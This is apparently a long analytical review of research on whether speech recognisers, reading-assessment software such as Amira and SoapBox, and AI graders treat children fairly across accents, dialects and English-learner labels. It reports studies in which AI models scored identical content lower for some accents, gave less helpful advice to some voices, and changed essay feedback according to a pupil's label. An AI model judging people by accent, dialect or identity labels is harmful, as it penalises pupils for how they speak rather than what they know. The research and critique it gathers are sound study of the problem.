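Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested ten recognisers on more than 300 varieties of English and found that the relative gap in error rates between native and second-language speakers tended to widen as models improved. The error rate for second-language speakers was 244% higher than for native speakers with the smallest Whisper model and 504% higher with the medium model. They report no separate results for children.

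Those averages combine very different recordings, such as native speakers reading in a laboratory and learners taking a speaking test. In one of the collections, the Speech Accent Archive, everyone reads the same paragraph, which makes for a fairer comparison. The last two columns here are calculated from the error rates that Roll and Graham report:

| Whisper model | Native speakers | Second-language speakers | Difference | Ratio |
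|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |

With the larger models, the ratio between the two groups' error rates rises, as Roll and Graham stress, but the difference falls by more than half. Second-language speakers gained more correctly transcribed words than native speakers did. Calling this a worsening disparity is incomplete because it leaves out a real improvement for pupils in lessons.

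The gains varied by first language. One of the better models had an error rate of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, compared with 5.5% for speakers of languages whose stress patterns are closer to English. Roll and Graham suspect that habits of pitch and rhythm carry over into English. Differences in the speakers' English proficiency might also contribute.

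In the benchmark by Ginjala and colleagues, the effect of model size depended on the model family and the groups compared. Their ratios compare the worst-served group with the best-served group. Neither of their two main collections was made to study children.

| Models, from smaller to larger | Ratio across ethnic groups | Ratio across accents |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper small to large-v3 | 4.04 to 3.13 | 3.23 to 5.34 |
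| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B to 1.7B | 3.68 to 3.03 | 2.72 to 1.82 |

Whisper's accent ratio widened largely because of Indian-accented speech. When transcribing this accent, the large model often invented words and sometimes repeated phrases over and over. It turned a remark about growing sea monkeys into "go and see what happens". Its error rate for Indian accents was 19.0%, compared with 17.6% for the small model, even though it was more accurate overall. The ethnic ratio was narrower partly because large-v3 did poorly with white speakers. Its error rates were 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, both above its overall rate of 7.8%.

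Qwen3-ASR is the best evidence for the optimists, since the larger model was more accurate and more even on both measures. But when Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise, the larger model's accent ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.96, because errors increased for Indian accents and hardly changed for Canadian ones. Silence also caused problems for some models. Inserting a pause a quarter as long as the recording raised the small Whisper model's accent ratio from 3.23 to 15. A ratio measured on clean recordings of fluent readers may therefore be a poor guide to how a model performs in a classroom.

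In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech recognition had become fairer across accents over time. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English, none of them a collection of children's speech. In each set, they measured the gap in error rate between a standard accent, American or British, and the accent with the highest average error rate. These gaps averaged between 9 and 26 percentage points. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had begun to widen again with the latest releases.

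Metzger and colleagues found that new systems sometimes performed far worse than older ones on minority accents. In one set, the error rate for speakers whose first language is Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the Whisper version before it. They attribute this to developers always testing new systems on mainstream American English, so that they notice when performance gets worse there but can miss it on other accents. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations that these systems' developers had published considered accent diversity at all.

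This is good evidence that a newer recogniser is not automatically fairer, but weaker evidence that progress has stalled. Sixteen systems are too few to reveal a gradual trend reliably, and some of them had other purposes. Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and a developer making an English tutor could have stayed with Whisper. That developer needs to know whether the best available system is improving for each accent, which an average trend across all releases doesn't show.

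Scale seems to reduce errors for most groups, but it doesn't seem likely to close the gaps between them by itself. Larger models have often reduced the number of extra errors that disadvantaged speakers face, but they have not reliably made the remaining errors more even across groups. One widely used model got worse for a very large group of English speakers as it grew. The newest systems in these tests date from early 2026, so current ones may do better, but a developer would need to check this for each group of users.

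There is little evidence on how model size affects error rates for children. With the Syrian pupils, Whisper's error rate fell from 415% for the smallest model to 66% for large-v3, but even large-v3's transcripts were close to useless. Large-v3 Turbo, a smaller version of large-v3 that a company might choose to save money or time, had an error rate of 125%, nearly twice as high.

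## Whether reading tutors score children fairly when they know the text

Scoring a child's reading is easier than general speech recognition because the expected words are already on the page. That should remove some of the errors that accents and dialects cause, but the software still has to decide whether a pronunciation counts as the printed word. There is little public evidence on how consistently it does this across accents and dialects. The evidence is mainly one study of kindergarten pupils, an older study of children retelling a story, and many figures from the company that makes Amira.

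### From sound to verdict

Suppose the page has the word "cold". Speech verification begins as speech recognition does, by cutting the recording into short frames and measuring the sound energy in each. A neural network then estimates how probable each speech sound is in each frame. The software lines up these estimates with the sounds it expects, here k, o, l and d, and combines them into a match score for the word. The SoapBox engine gives a score from 0 to 100. Whoever builds the test chooses a threshold, and the software counts words that reach it as correct.

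If a child drops the final d when reading "cold" aloud, the software might give the first three sounds 95, 90 and 85 and the missing d 20. Real engines have their own formulas, but a simple average would be 72.5, so the child would pass at a threshold of 70 and fail at 80. If the developer also listed "coal" as an acceptable answer, the three remaining sounds would average 90 and the child would pass at either threshold, but so would a child who mistook "cold" for "coal".

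A higher threshold catches more misread words but also rejects more words that the child read correctly (false alarms). If few of the training voices sounded like a certain group of children, that group's correct readings will tend to get lower match scores, so a single threshold will reject more of them. Lowering the threshold for that group alone would reduce its false alarms, but the software would then miss more of the group's reading mistakes.

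### SoapBox and human assessors in kindergarten

In a study published in 2026, researchers tested the SoapBox engine on 429 kindergarten pupils from 20 schools in three American states. The children blended spoken word parts into whole words, named pictures, and read single words aloud. A trained assessor marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the engine scored the same answers. Only the last task involves reading, but the engine had the expected answers for all three.

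The word-reading results show the trade-off clearly. These rates treat the assessor's mark as the truth:

| Threshold | False alarms (correct words rejected) | Misses (misread words passed) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 23% |
| 60 | 23% | 18% |
| 70 | 29% | 12% |
| 80 | 35% | 8% |
| 90 | 48% | 3% |

No threshold worked well for both correct and misread words. At a threshold of 50, the software rejected about one in five correct words and passed nearly a quarter of the misread ones. The best threshold also differed between words. For "after", the software matched the assessors perfectly at 50 and much less well at 90, while for "light" it did far better at 90. The researchers suggest setting a separate threshold for each word.

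Picture naming went somewhat better, with 13% false alarms and 14% misses at a threshold of 50. Blending went very badly. The assessors accepted 66% of the answers and the software 23%, even at its most lenient setting, and it rejected 74% of the answers that the assessors had accepted. Children often pause or correct themselves while putting sounds together, which the researchers think may have confused the engine. (In discussing this task, they describe the false alarm and miss figures the wrong way round. Software that accepts 23% of all answers can't have accepted nearly all of the 66% that the assessors did.)

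The researchers reported separate results for white and Black children:

| Task and threshold | False alarms, white | False alarms, Black | Misses, white | Misses, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending, 50 | 74% | 72% | 6% | 5% |
| Picture naming, 50 | 14% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Word reading, 50 | 15% | 12% | 28% | 33% |
| Word reading, 80 | 31% | 29% | 6% | 11% |

These results are fairly good for SoapBox, whose software rejected correct answers about equally often for both groups. It may have accepted more of the Black children's misreadings as correct, but those children made few misreadings, so this difference is uncertain.

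The same study also found a lower Cohen's kappa for Black children than for white children, but this is not evidence that the software scored Black children less accurately. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For word reading at a threshold of 80, kappa was 0.47 for white children and 0.25 for Black children, a statistically significant difference. But kappa tends to fall when there are few mistakes to find, and the Black children in this sample read better. The assessors accepted 92% of their words, compared with 78% for white children. If the software had made errors at the same rates on the Black children's readings as on the white children's, kappa for the Black children would have been only about 0.24.

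When a child makes few mistakes, most of the software's corrections will be wrong, even if its false alarm rate is the same for everyone. At a threshold of 50, the assessors accepted 66% of the words that the software flagged for Black children, compared with 42% for white children.

The researchers also raise the possibility that the assessors were biased, which would undermine their marks as a standard for the software. In the blending task, the assessors accepted 74% of white children's answers and 59% of Black children's, while the software accepted 25% and 23%. Bias is possible, but these figures are weak evidence of it, because software that rejects most correct answers from everyone will shrink any difference between groups. At the error rates in this task, a real gap of 15 points would appear as about 3 points in the software's scores.

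The study has two larger gaps. The researchers recorded children's race but not how they spoke, so the study can't show what happened to the children who used African American English most. The researchers also report no separate results for the children outside the white and Black groups, who include Hispanic, Asian and multiracial children and those whose parents gave no race. For word reading, the false alarm rate was 15% for white children, 12% for Black children and 19% for the full sample, so unless the published table contains a mistake, the rate for the remaining children must have been above 19%.

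### Scoring a story that the child retells

In some tests, the scorer knows what content to expect but not the exact words. In 2023, Johnson, Veeramani and colleagues tried to automate the scoring of one such test in *An Equitable Framework for Automatically Assessing Children's Oral Narrative Language Abilities*. Staff read a story to 184 pupils in grades 3 to 8 in the Atlanta area and asked them to retell it. Pupils earn points on this test for certain keywords if they use them in the right order and tense. Whisper transcribed the recordings, and two programs used the transcripts to place each child in one of five score bands.

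Whisper's word error rate was nearly the same for the 116 speakers of African American English (26.8%) as for the other 68 pupils (25.4%), many of whom would have spoken with Southern features. The scoring was less even:

| Share of pupils placed in the right band | African American English | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching, human transcripts | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Keyword matching, Whisper transcripts | 84.4% | 89.7% |
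| Trained language model, human transcripts | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Trained language model, Whisper transcripts | 94.1% | 99.2% |

With keyword matching, the gap appeared only when Whisper supplied the transcript. The trained model was more accurate for both groups, but it had a gap of 5 points even on perfect transcripts, so better speech recognition would not have closed it. The model misplaced about 6% of one group and 1% of the other, so Johnson and colleagues are generous in describing it as relatively unbiased across dialects. But each test used only the 40% of pupils held back from training, so the gap amounts to two or three children per test. The model also did worse with children who had reading or language disorders, and the published results don't show whether those children were spread evenly across the dialect groups.

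The system's language models are now old, but the experiment is still a useful template because running the scorer on both human and machine transcripts shows which part of the system causes a gap between groups. Later work from the same laboratory, *Addressing Bias in Automated Child Language Assessment*, recommends measuring these gaps instead of reporting only overall accuracy.

### Amira's case

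In a May 2026 white paper, Amira Learning makes the most detailed public argument that a listening product can score all groups fairly. The paper's figures are the company's own unless noted otherwise. The company calls its method "reading error detection", and it judges decoding instead of transcribing speech.

Amira Learning trained its model on more than 100,000 hours of children's speech from real assessments. Experts marked a smaller set by hand, in which African American pupils make up 25%, English learners 28%, other American pupils 33% and pupils outside the United States 14%. These experts follow a rule not to mark stable features of a child's speech as errors, which the company considers its most important safeguard.

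The rule is sensible but hard to apply. One of the company's examples is a Spanish speaker who says h for j. Spanish uses the letter j for a sound much like the English h, so a child who reads "jam" as "ham" may be applying Spanish spelling rules to an English word, which is a reading error that a teacher would want to know about. An annotator also needs to hear several examples from the same child before calling a pattern stable.

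Besides the sound of the reading, Amira Learning's model uses the pupil's grade from the school roster, and it adapts to the speech associated with each pupil's login. The company warns that a third-grader listed as a first-grader will get inaccurate scores, which implies that the same reading can be scored differently depending on the roster. The white paper does not list the other roster information that the model uses. If that information included English learner status, it would matter a great deal for fairness.

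The company's main comparisons between groups look like this:

| Measure | English learners | Black or African American pupils | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency, kindergarten to grade 2 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 (not English learners; white) |
| "Agreement with humans", kindergarten to grade 2 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.97 (not English learners); 0.91–0.97 (white) |
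| Words scored as the experts scored them, test recordings | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.0% (other American pupils) |
| Correlation with human scores for words read correctly per minute | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.997 (other American pupils) |

In spring 2026 Amira Learning also compared Amira with human scorers in seven schools of an unnamed Texas district. Across 1,827 readings and 301,858 words, Amira and the human scorers agreed on 96.9% of words, with 97.2% agreement for native English speakers and 95.8% for pupils with another native language. The company's own staff ran the study with the district, and its chief AI scientist reviewed the results, though the company presents the study as independent validation.

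Together, these figures make it unlikely that Amira fails any large group badly. They are less useful for detecting moderate bias, each for a different reason.

### What agreement and correlation can hide

If a child misreads only 5% of words, software that marks every word correct will still agree with a human listener on 95% of them, so agreement rates in the mid-90s are less impressive than they look. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, and software that marked every word correct would have a kappa of 0. In Texas, Amira's average kappa was 0.71 for native English speakers and 0.68 for other children, so it is clearly doing more than passing every word.

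But neither agreement nor kappa shows which kind of mistake the software makes. Imagine two groups of children who each read 1,000 words and misread 50 of them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Misread words that the software passes | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correct words that the software rejects | 5 of 950 | 25 of 950 |
| Agreement with human scorers | 97% | 97% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.73 |

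Agreement is the same for both groups, and both kappas are above the 0.6 that Amira Learning cites as substantial agreement. Group B has the higher kappa, but its children get five times as many false corrections as children in group A, while the software misses half of the mistakes in group A. A tutor's reported accuracy could be equal for two groups even when its errors differ this much between them.

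In the Texas results, the software and the human scorers disagreed on 2.8% of words for native English speakers and 4.2% for non-native speakers, or about four words compared with six in a 150-word passage. The company attributes the difference to normal variation between scorers, but gives no margin of error. It also gives the usual agreement between Amira and human scorers as 96 to 97% in one place and 95 to 97% in another, and the 95.8% agreement for non-native speakers falls only within the second range. A gap of this size may not matter much for most children, but that depends partly on whether the extra disagreements are false alarms, and on whether they are spread evenly or fall on a few children with strong accents.

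Correlations also don't measure whether scores are too low overall. Suppose three children read 60, 90 and 120 words correctly per minute, and the software gives them 50, 80 and 110. Each score is ten words too low, but the correlation is 1 because the differences between the children are unchanged. If the software did this only to African American pupils, the correlation between its scores and human scores for that group would still be 1. A correlation of 0.990 within that group is therefore no evidence that their scores are as high as they should be.

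The column headed "agreement with humans" has the same weakness. Amira Learning's *Amira ISIP Assess Technical Guide*, the source of these tables, explains that the figures are correlations between composite scores from the software and from human raters, not the percentage of words on which the two agreed. The number of pupils also differs between tables. For first grade, the guide gives 6,771 pupils overall, 7,856 when divided by gender and 8,442 when divided by English learner status, so the tables can't all describe the same sample.

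Internal consistency is even weaker evidence of accuracy, because it measures only how well a child's results on different items agree with each other. If software marks a child down on nearly every item because of how the child pronounces vowels, those results will agree well, and the bias may even raise the reliability figure.

### Whether item analysis would reveal a bias

A lower average score for one group doesn't prove that a test is biased, because the groups may have been taught differently. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for test developers, warns that comparing total scores can lead to wrong conclusions about fairness. The company's comparison of English learners' results in New Mexico calls for caution for the same reason. Test developers therefore look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when children from two groups who have the same overall ability have different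 chances of getting an item right.

Amira Learning uses a standard model of how a child's ability relates to the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the child's reading ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker readers. When θ equals b, the child has a 50% chance of answering correctly. To look for DIF, the company lets a and b differ between two groups and checks whether this fits the answers better than using the same values for everyone.

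The analysis found few items with differential item functioning (DIF). In kindergarten, 6 of 124 items (4.8%) worked differently for Black and white pupils, as did 3 of 123 in first grade and 5 of 100 in second grade. For Hispanic and white pupils, the numbers were 1, 5 and 3. The company aims to keep the share below 5%, since some items will show DIF by chance, and it removed the items it had flagged.

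The trouble is that θ also comes from the software's scores. Suppose two groups read equally well, but the software is a little harsher on one of them for every word:

| Word | Share passed, group 1 | Share passed, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 90% | 85% |
| "ship" | 80% | 71% |
| "bright" | 60% | 48% |

In the model, a fair test would produce exactly this pattern if group 2 were weaker readers by half a unit of θ. Someone analyzing only the software's scores would conclude that group 2 reads less well and that no word is biased.

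Test answers alone can't separate a difference in ability between two groups from a bias that runs through the whole test, and a larger sample would not change that. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) sets out the mathematics. Let β be the difference in average ability between the groups, γ the extra advantage or handicap that an item gives one of them, and a how strongly answers to that item depend on ability. Adding any number c to β and subtracting a × c from the γ of every item leaves the model's fit to the answers exactly the same.

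*Differential Item Functioning* (2026) explains that one item known to be fair to both groups, called an anchor, is enough to resolve this. Reading tests could get anchors from answers that don't depend on the child's voice, or from words that human listeners have scored. Amira's screener includes tasks that children answer by clicking or typing, so it may already have items that could serve as anchors, but the company doesn't mention an anchor in its account of its differential item functioning (DIF) analysis.

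Amira Learning argues that any bias from its speech scoring would show up in its DIF results, but this holds only for a bias that affects some words more than others. If the software penalised children for shortening a final pair of consonants, such as the ld in "cold" or the sk in "desk", those words should stand out from "cat" and "ship". The results would not show a bias that lowers all of a group's scores in the same way, as might happen if the software handled those children's voices less well.

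The DIF analysis is also old and small. Amira Learning ran it on data from 2020, with around 700 pupils per grade for most tasks and fewer than 250 for some. The analysis compared boys with girls, and Black and Hispanic pupils with white pupils, but the guide's section on DIF has no comparison for English learners. Yet the white paper lists DIF analysis as done for English learners in a comparison of Amira with rival products.

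### The figures that would answer these questions

Four kinds of figures would go a long way towards showing whether Amira scores children fairly:

- False alarm and miss rates for each group, with margins of error, for children reading the same passages.
- The same rates by accent and dialect. Race and English learner status are poor substitutes, because children within each group speak very differently.
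- The spread across individual children, such as the share who get more than five false corrections in a passage.
- Agreement between human listeners who know the children's dialect and score the recordings without seeing the software's verdicts. This would show how much disagreement is normal, and how much of Amira's apparent accuracy comes from sharing the scorers' own biases.

The spread matters because a fair average can hide unfair treatment of particular children. *Realizing fairness through accessibility for all test takers and for specific groups* (2025) says that the standards for educational testing in the United States recognise several views of fairness. One is the absence of measurement bias, and another is whether each individual's score can be interpreted correctly.

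Neither the white paper nor the technical guide gives each group's false alarm or miss rates for words. The guide reports how well the whole screener identifies children at risk, using another reading test as the standard. In the winter of first grade, the screener caught 84% of the children whom the other test placed at risk and cleared 88% of the rest. But the company breaks these results down by grade, not by race, language or dialect.

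The first set of figures would take little work to produce. For the Texas study, the company already has human and software verdicts on each of more than 300,000 words, along with the pupil's native language for nearly all the readings. It would only have to count how many disagreements were correct words that Amira rejected and how many were misread words that Amira accepted.

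## Whether AI models grade accent and dialect instead of content

Even if the speech recogniser gets every word right, an AI tutor may still mark a child's answer down, or reply less helpfully, because of how the child sounds or writes. There is evidence that AI models do this in some tasks, but the effects vary widely, and few of the experiments used real pupils' schoolwork.

What a developer can do about a bias depends on its cause. A model may respond to the language itself, such as the pronunciation of a vowel or a missing "is", or to a label, such as a line in its instructions saying that the pupil is an English learner. A developer can easily delete a label, but removing an accent requires transcribing the speech, which reintroduces recognition errors.

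### Scores for the same words in different accents

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Washington reported a direct test in which four models scored the delivery and content of identical scripts, spoken in five accents, from one to seven. Chinese and Nigerian accents received lower scores, although the models could transcribe the words accurately. The researchers also ran a check with 52 human speakers, but if they were evenly divided among the five accents, each accent had about ten speakers, so a few unusual voices could shift an accent's average score.

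Because the scripts were identical, any difference in content scores between accents is a mistake. Delivery scores are harder to interpret because they are supposed to reflect how someone speaks, and a listener who finds an accent hard to follow might give a lower score in good faith. A tutor that marks spoken science explanations needs only the content score, so its developer needs to know whether the model can score content separately from delivery.

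Speech language models seem bad at ignoring irrelevant features of a recording. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six as judges of speech, and all six tended to rate louder audio more highly. The effect was clearest when a model compared two recordings, and it often did not show when the model scored one recording at a time. Huo and colleagues did not study accents, but a tutor that favours loud recordings would disadvantage a shy child or one with a cheap headset.

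Accent matters less when a model only has to answer a question correctly. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) measured how accurately models answer spoken multiple-choice questions. In one set of results for Voxtral, a family of speech language models, accuracy was between 78.8% and 80.5% for American, British and Indian voices. Reordering the answer options changed accuracy by 1 to 5 points, often more than accent did. A model can therefore understand a speaker well and still be biased when judging them.

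### Whether some accents get less helpful replies

A tutor also explains and advises, so bias could make its explanations worse for some speakers. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in everyday advice. They wrote 40 questions and used voice cloning to produce each in six accents, in a male and a female voice, with and without hesitations. They played the 960 recordings to three speech language models and collected 2,880 replies. They compared the replies in four ways, and hid the accent behind each reply from both the human raters and the AI judge, a Gemini model from Google.

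| Method | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each reply from 1 to 5 | Gemini | No significant difference in helpfulness between accents |
| Pick the more helpful of two replies | Gemini | Replies to Eastern European accents won 142 comparisons and lost 192, with the rest tied |
| Pick the best and worst of six replies | Gemini | No accent differed significantly from American English |
| Pick the most and least helpful of four replies | 18 people | Replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents ranked significantly below replies to American ones |

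The team turned the human choices into a "worth" for each accent, written π. In the model they used, the chance that a rater prefers a reply to accent a over a reply to accent b is

P(a over b) = πₐ / (πₐ + π_b)

Replies to American English had a worth of 0.202, and replies to the Eastern European accent had a worth of 0.114. A rater would therefore choose the reply to the American voice over the reply to the Eastern European one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if accent made no difference. Replies to Indian English had the highest worth, 0.249, so the models did not simply favour speakers from the United States and Britain.

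The replies were equally polite to all speakers. The less helpful ones were mostly short and generic, and a speaker who saw only their own reply could not tell that another voice got a better one. The models were also poor at identifying accents when asked, guessing "American" for 95% of the recordings, so asking a model to identify accents does not show whether accents affect its replies.

There are two reasons for caution. First, each accent came from only one man and one woman, so the differences in ratings may come from a particular voice or a flaw in its clone. Second, the model with the largest difference between accents, LFM2-Audio, may have failed to recognize the words. When the team asked it to transcribe the questions, its word error rate was 15% for the southern British voices and 57% for the Eastern European ones, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead. Qwen3-Omni,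 which transcribed every accent well, had a spread of only 0.14 points between accents on the five-point scale and produced just four of the 879 replies that Gemini rated 1 or 2.

### Why the speech results differ in strength

The Washington researchers asked models to score a speaker, which invites a judgement about the voice. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues asked for advice on a question to which accent was irrelevant and had someone else judge the text of the reply, so accent could affect the ratings only by changing that text. Their single ratings were also coarse, with many replies rated 3, which would hide small differences. Both studies included a Chinese accent and found some disadvantage for it, but only the Washington study reported on a Nigerian accent.

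*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that models were less biased when they assessed people than in other tasks, which suggests that asking for a judgement is not the main reason for the bias. The study gave twelve models five tasks, using recordings of 406 people with six first languages, all reading the same English paragraph. In one task, the model acted as a hiring manager and reviewed the speaker as a job candidate. In another, it suggested hobbies.

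Lin and colleagues measured how far the mix of answers differed between groups, on a scale from 0 (the same mix for every group) to 100 (no overlap). With two groups and two possible hobbies, a score of 10 would mean that the model suggested hiking to 60% of one group and 50% of the other. Averaged over the twelve models, the scores for accent were:

| Task | Average difference between accents |
|---|---|
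| Suggest hobbies | 12.3 |
| Profile a shopper | 11.7 |
| Write the speaker a story about an imaginary person | 9.9 |
| Cast the speaker in a film | 8.3 |
| Review a job candidate | 2.3 |

This is some evidence that models are more careful when a task resembles a formal assessment. But it contradicts the Washington result less than it seems to, because all six groups in the main accent test were second-language speakers. A model that marked them all down equally relative to native speakers would have scored 0. Four models scored 0 on the job review, probably because they gave nearly everyone the same verdict on a paragraph that had nothing to do with the job. In a second set of recordings, with 24 speakers reading 400 sentences each, seven of the twelve models showed small but statistically significant differences on the same task.

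Tutors do something similar to suggesting a hobby when they choose an example or a story to interest a child. A tutor that based these choices on accent could steer children towards stereotypes even if accent didn't affect their marks.

Some apparent accent bias may also be a response to the speaker's perceived identity. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, by Kim, Yoo and colleagues, paired the same recording of a native speaker with different faces and had models rate the speaker's proficiency, so any change in the rating must come from the face. The effect differed between English and Korean. An AI tutor that receives camera video or a profile picture could rate a child's speech differently because of the child's face, even if the child has a standard accent.

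As far as their designs show, none of these experiments used a child's own spoken answer to a school question. They give a developer good reason to test for accent bias, but a school can't use them to estimate how many marks a pupil would lose.

### What dialect suggests about a writer

Written dialect can also affect how a model describes a person. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Rita Orji and Chowdhury Abdullah described giving ten models the same sentences in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" and "irresponsible". They never mentioned race, so any difference between versions came from the language rather than a racial label. The models associated different dialects with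 different stereotypes, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026).

The problem also appears in German. A German and American team found that models including GPT-5 and Llama rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of Standard German, according to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025). Fleisig and colleagues had reported in 2024 that an older ChatGPT model responded to several non-standard varieties of English with more stereotyping and condescension than to standard American or British English.

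In Orji and Abdullah's housing experiment, models judged people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. Abdullah explains that this kind of bias lies in the probabilities a model gives to words, and that checks of its finished text can miss it. But a model may associate a dialect with carelessness and still mark a sum correctly, and the association does the pupil no direct harm if it never affects the mark or the reply. Tests on schoolwork are needed to find out whether it affects either.

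### Marks for maths answers

Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues ran such a test on real pupils' answers in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*. The answers came from ASSISTments, an American platform where middle and high school pupils solve maths problems and explain their reasoning. The researchers chose 394 answers with one of four grammatical features of African American English, such as "they be $20" for a price that is usually $20. They did not know how individual pupils spoke, but chose schools with many African American pupils.

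For each answer, the team made a copy that changed only the feature under study. One pupil had written, "Its N because you is talking bout answers." The copy changed "you is" to "you are" but kept "bout" and the missing apostrophe. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored both versions. Small changes in the number of dialect features did not affect its scores.

This is reassuring, since even a slight penalty would add up. On the 0-to-4 scale the team describes, a pupil who lost 0.2 points on each of 25 problems would lose 5 points out of 100. That loss would be unjustified, because the mathematical content was the same in both versions.

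But most of the copies still contained other non-standard grammar or spelling. If GPT-4o lowered the score of any answer that looked non-standard, it would have lowered both versions equally, and the comparison would have shown no difference. The experiment therefore tests the effect of one more dialect feature, not the effect of writing in dialect rather than standard language. A fully standardised third version of each answer would have tested that.

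Changes to the prompt, by contrast, did affect the scores. Siedahmed and colleagues tested whether telling GPT-4o about the dialect features would make a difference. This instruction is a kind of label, and it seems to have affected the scores more than the language did. But if the original scores were right, an instruction that raises dialect writers' scores makes the grading less accurate.

A developer who wanted to give the model this information automatically would also need to detect dialect reliably. The team searched for likely word sequences and then checked the results by hand. Of the 143 answers the search flagged as containing the kind of "be" used in "they be $20", only 52 did.

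Siedahmed and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which GPT-4 was slightly less biased than human markers when it scored essays with African American English features. Its written feedback was worse, because it misidentified parts of speech and focused too much on the sentences in dialect. The problem was reduced but not removed when the researchers described the dialect in the prompt and asked the model to treat the essay as if pupils had been told to write in their own voice.

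### Marks for science answers

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, studied short answers from California's eighth-grade state science test. To score them, they fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model than those in current tutors, on answers that humans had scored 0, 1 or 2. The model received no label identifying English learners, so any bias had to come through the writing.

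The team trained separate versions on answers from English learners only, from other pupils only, from the natural mix of the two, and from equal numbers of each. All four training sets for a question were the same size. The team then compared the gap between the two groups' average scores when humans marked the answers and when the software did. These are the middle values across the questions of each size:

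| English learners' answers per question | Human markers | Natural mix | Equal numbers | English learners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| About 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| About 200 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

With plenty of training data, the software reproduced the gap between groups in human markers' scores almost exactly, whatever the mix of answers it was trained on. With only about 200 English learners' answers, the mix mattered. Training on equal numbers of each group made the gap smaller than the one human markers had found. Training only on English learners reduced it further, but typical accuracy was just 54%, compared with about 76% for the two mixed versions. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better grading, since a useless program that gave every answer a 1 would have no gap.

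Guo and colleagues conclude that there is no bias when the training data are large enough. The averages support this, but the tests can't establish it as firmly as the researchers suggest. Only five questions had training data of the middle size. If the software's gap were equally likely to fall above or below the human gap on each question, all five would fall on the same side 6.25% of the time (2 × ½⁵). The usual threshold for significance is 5%, so the test of the gaps could not have found a significant difference for those questions, however biased the software was.

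They also report accuracy for all pupils together, only about 15% of whom were English learners. If the software were right on 94% of other pupils' answers and 84% of English learners' answers, the combined figure would be 92.5%, close to the 93% they report for the largest questions. Equal average gaps don't rule out lower accuracy for English learners either, because scores that are too high for some of them can cancel scores that are too low for others.

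Even so, this is the largest body of real schoolwork in this part of the research, and it shows no sign of a large penalty for English learners in science answers. The authors plausibly attribute this to the answers being short and to markers looking for a scientific idea, which a pupil can express in imperfect English. However, human marks were the standard throughout, so if the markers undervalued English learners' answers, the software will have learned to do the same.

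### Feedback that changes with the label

The clearest effect on written work comes from labels describing the pupil. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 real persuasive essays by eighth-graders. The models, all old by now, were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama. The instructions described the model as a middle school English teacher. The researchers then added one sentence about the pupil, such as that the pupil was an English learner, was Black or did not meet academic standards. They attached each label to every essay, regardless of who wrote it, so the writing was identical with and without the label.

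When pupils were labelled "English language learner", the models wrote more about spelling, verbs, tenses and vocabulary, and used words such as "evidence", "claim", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less. Comments for pupils labelled Hispanic also focused more on correct English, although the label included nothing about language. Comments for pupils labelled Black had more praise, with words such as "great" and "powerful", and fewer mentions of spelling, grammar or evidence.

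To measure the size of these shifts, Tan and colleagues took the 20 words most typical of the comments under each label and counted what share of all the words they made up, leaving out common words and those specific to the essay topic. The last column here adds their estimated effect to the share without a label:

| Label | Some of the typical words | Share without a label | Share with the label |
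|---|---|---|---|
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | try, shorter, simpler | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Hispanic | English, family, cultural | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Black | powerful, experience, great | 1.0% | 2.9% |

These figures somewhat overstate the effect. Tan and colleagues chose the words because they were more common under the label, then measured the increase in the same comments, so the share was bound to rise. They could have avoided this by choosing the words from half of the essays and counting them in the other half. The effect would probably remain, however, because they found similar themes in all four models.

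The models responded slightly to what the writing revealed about pupils' true characteristics, but the labels in the instructions often had effects about ten times as large. A pupil's name alone had a smaller and less consistent effect than the labels. The information a tutor receives from a school's class roster is therefore important. Two children who handed in the same essay could get different comments if only one was listed as an English learner, and neither the children nor their teacher would see the sentence in the instructions that caused the difference.

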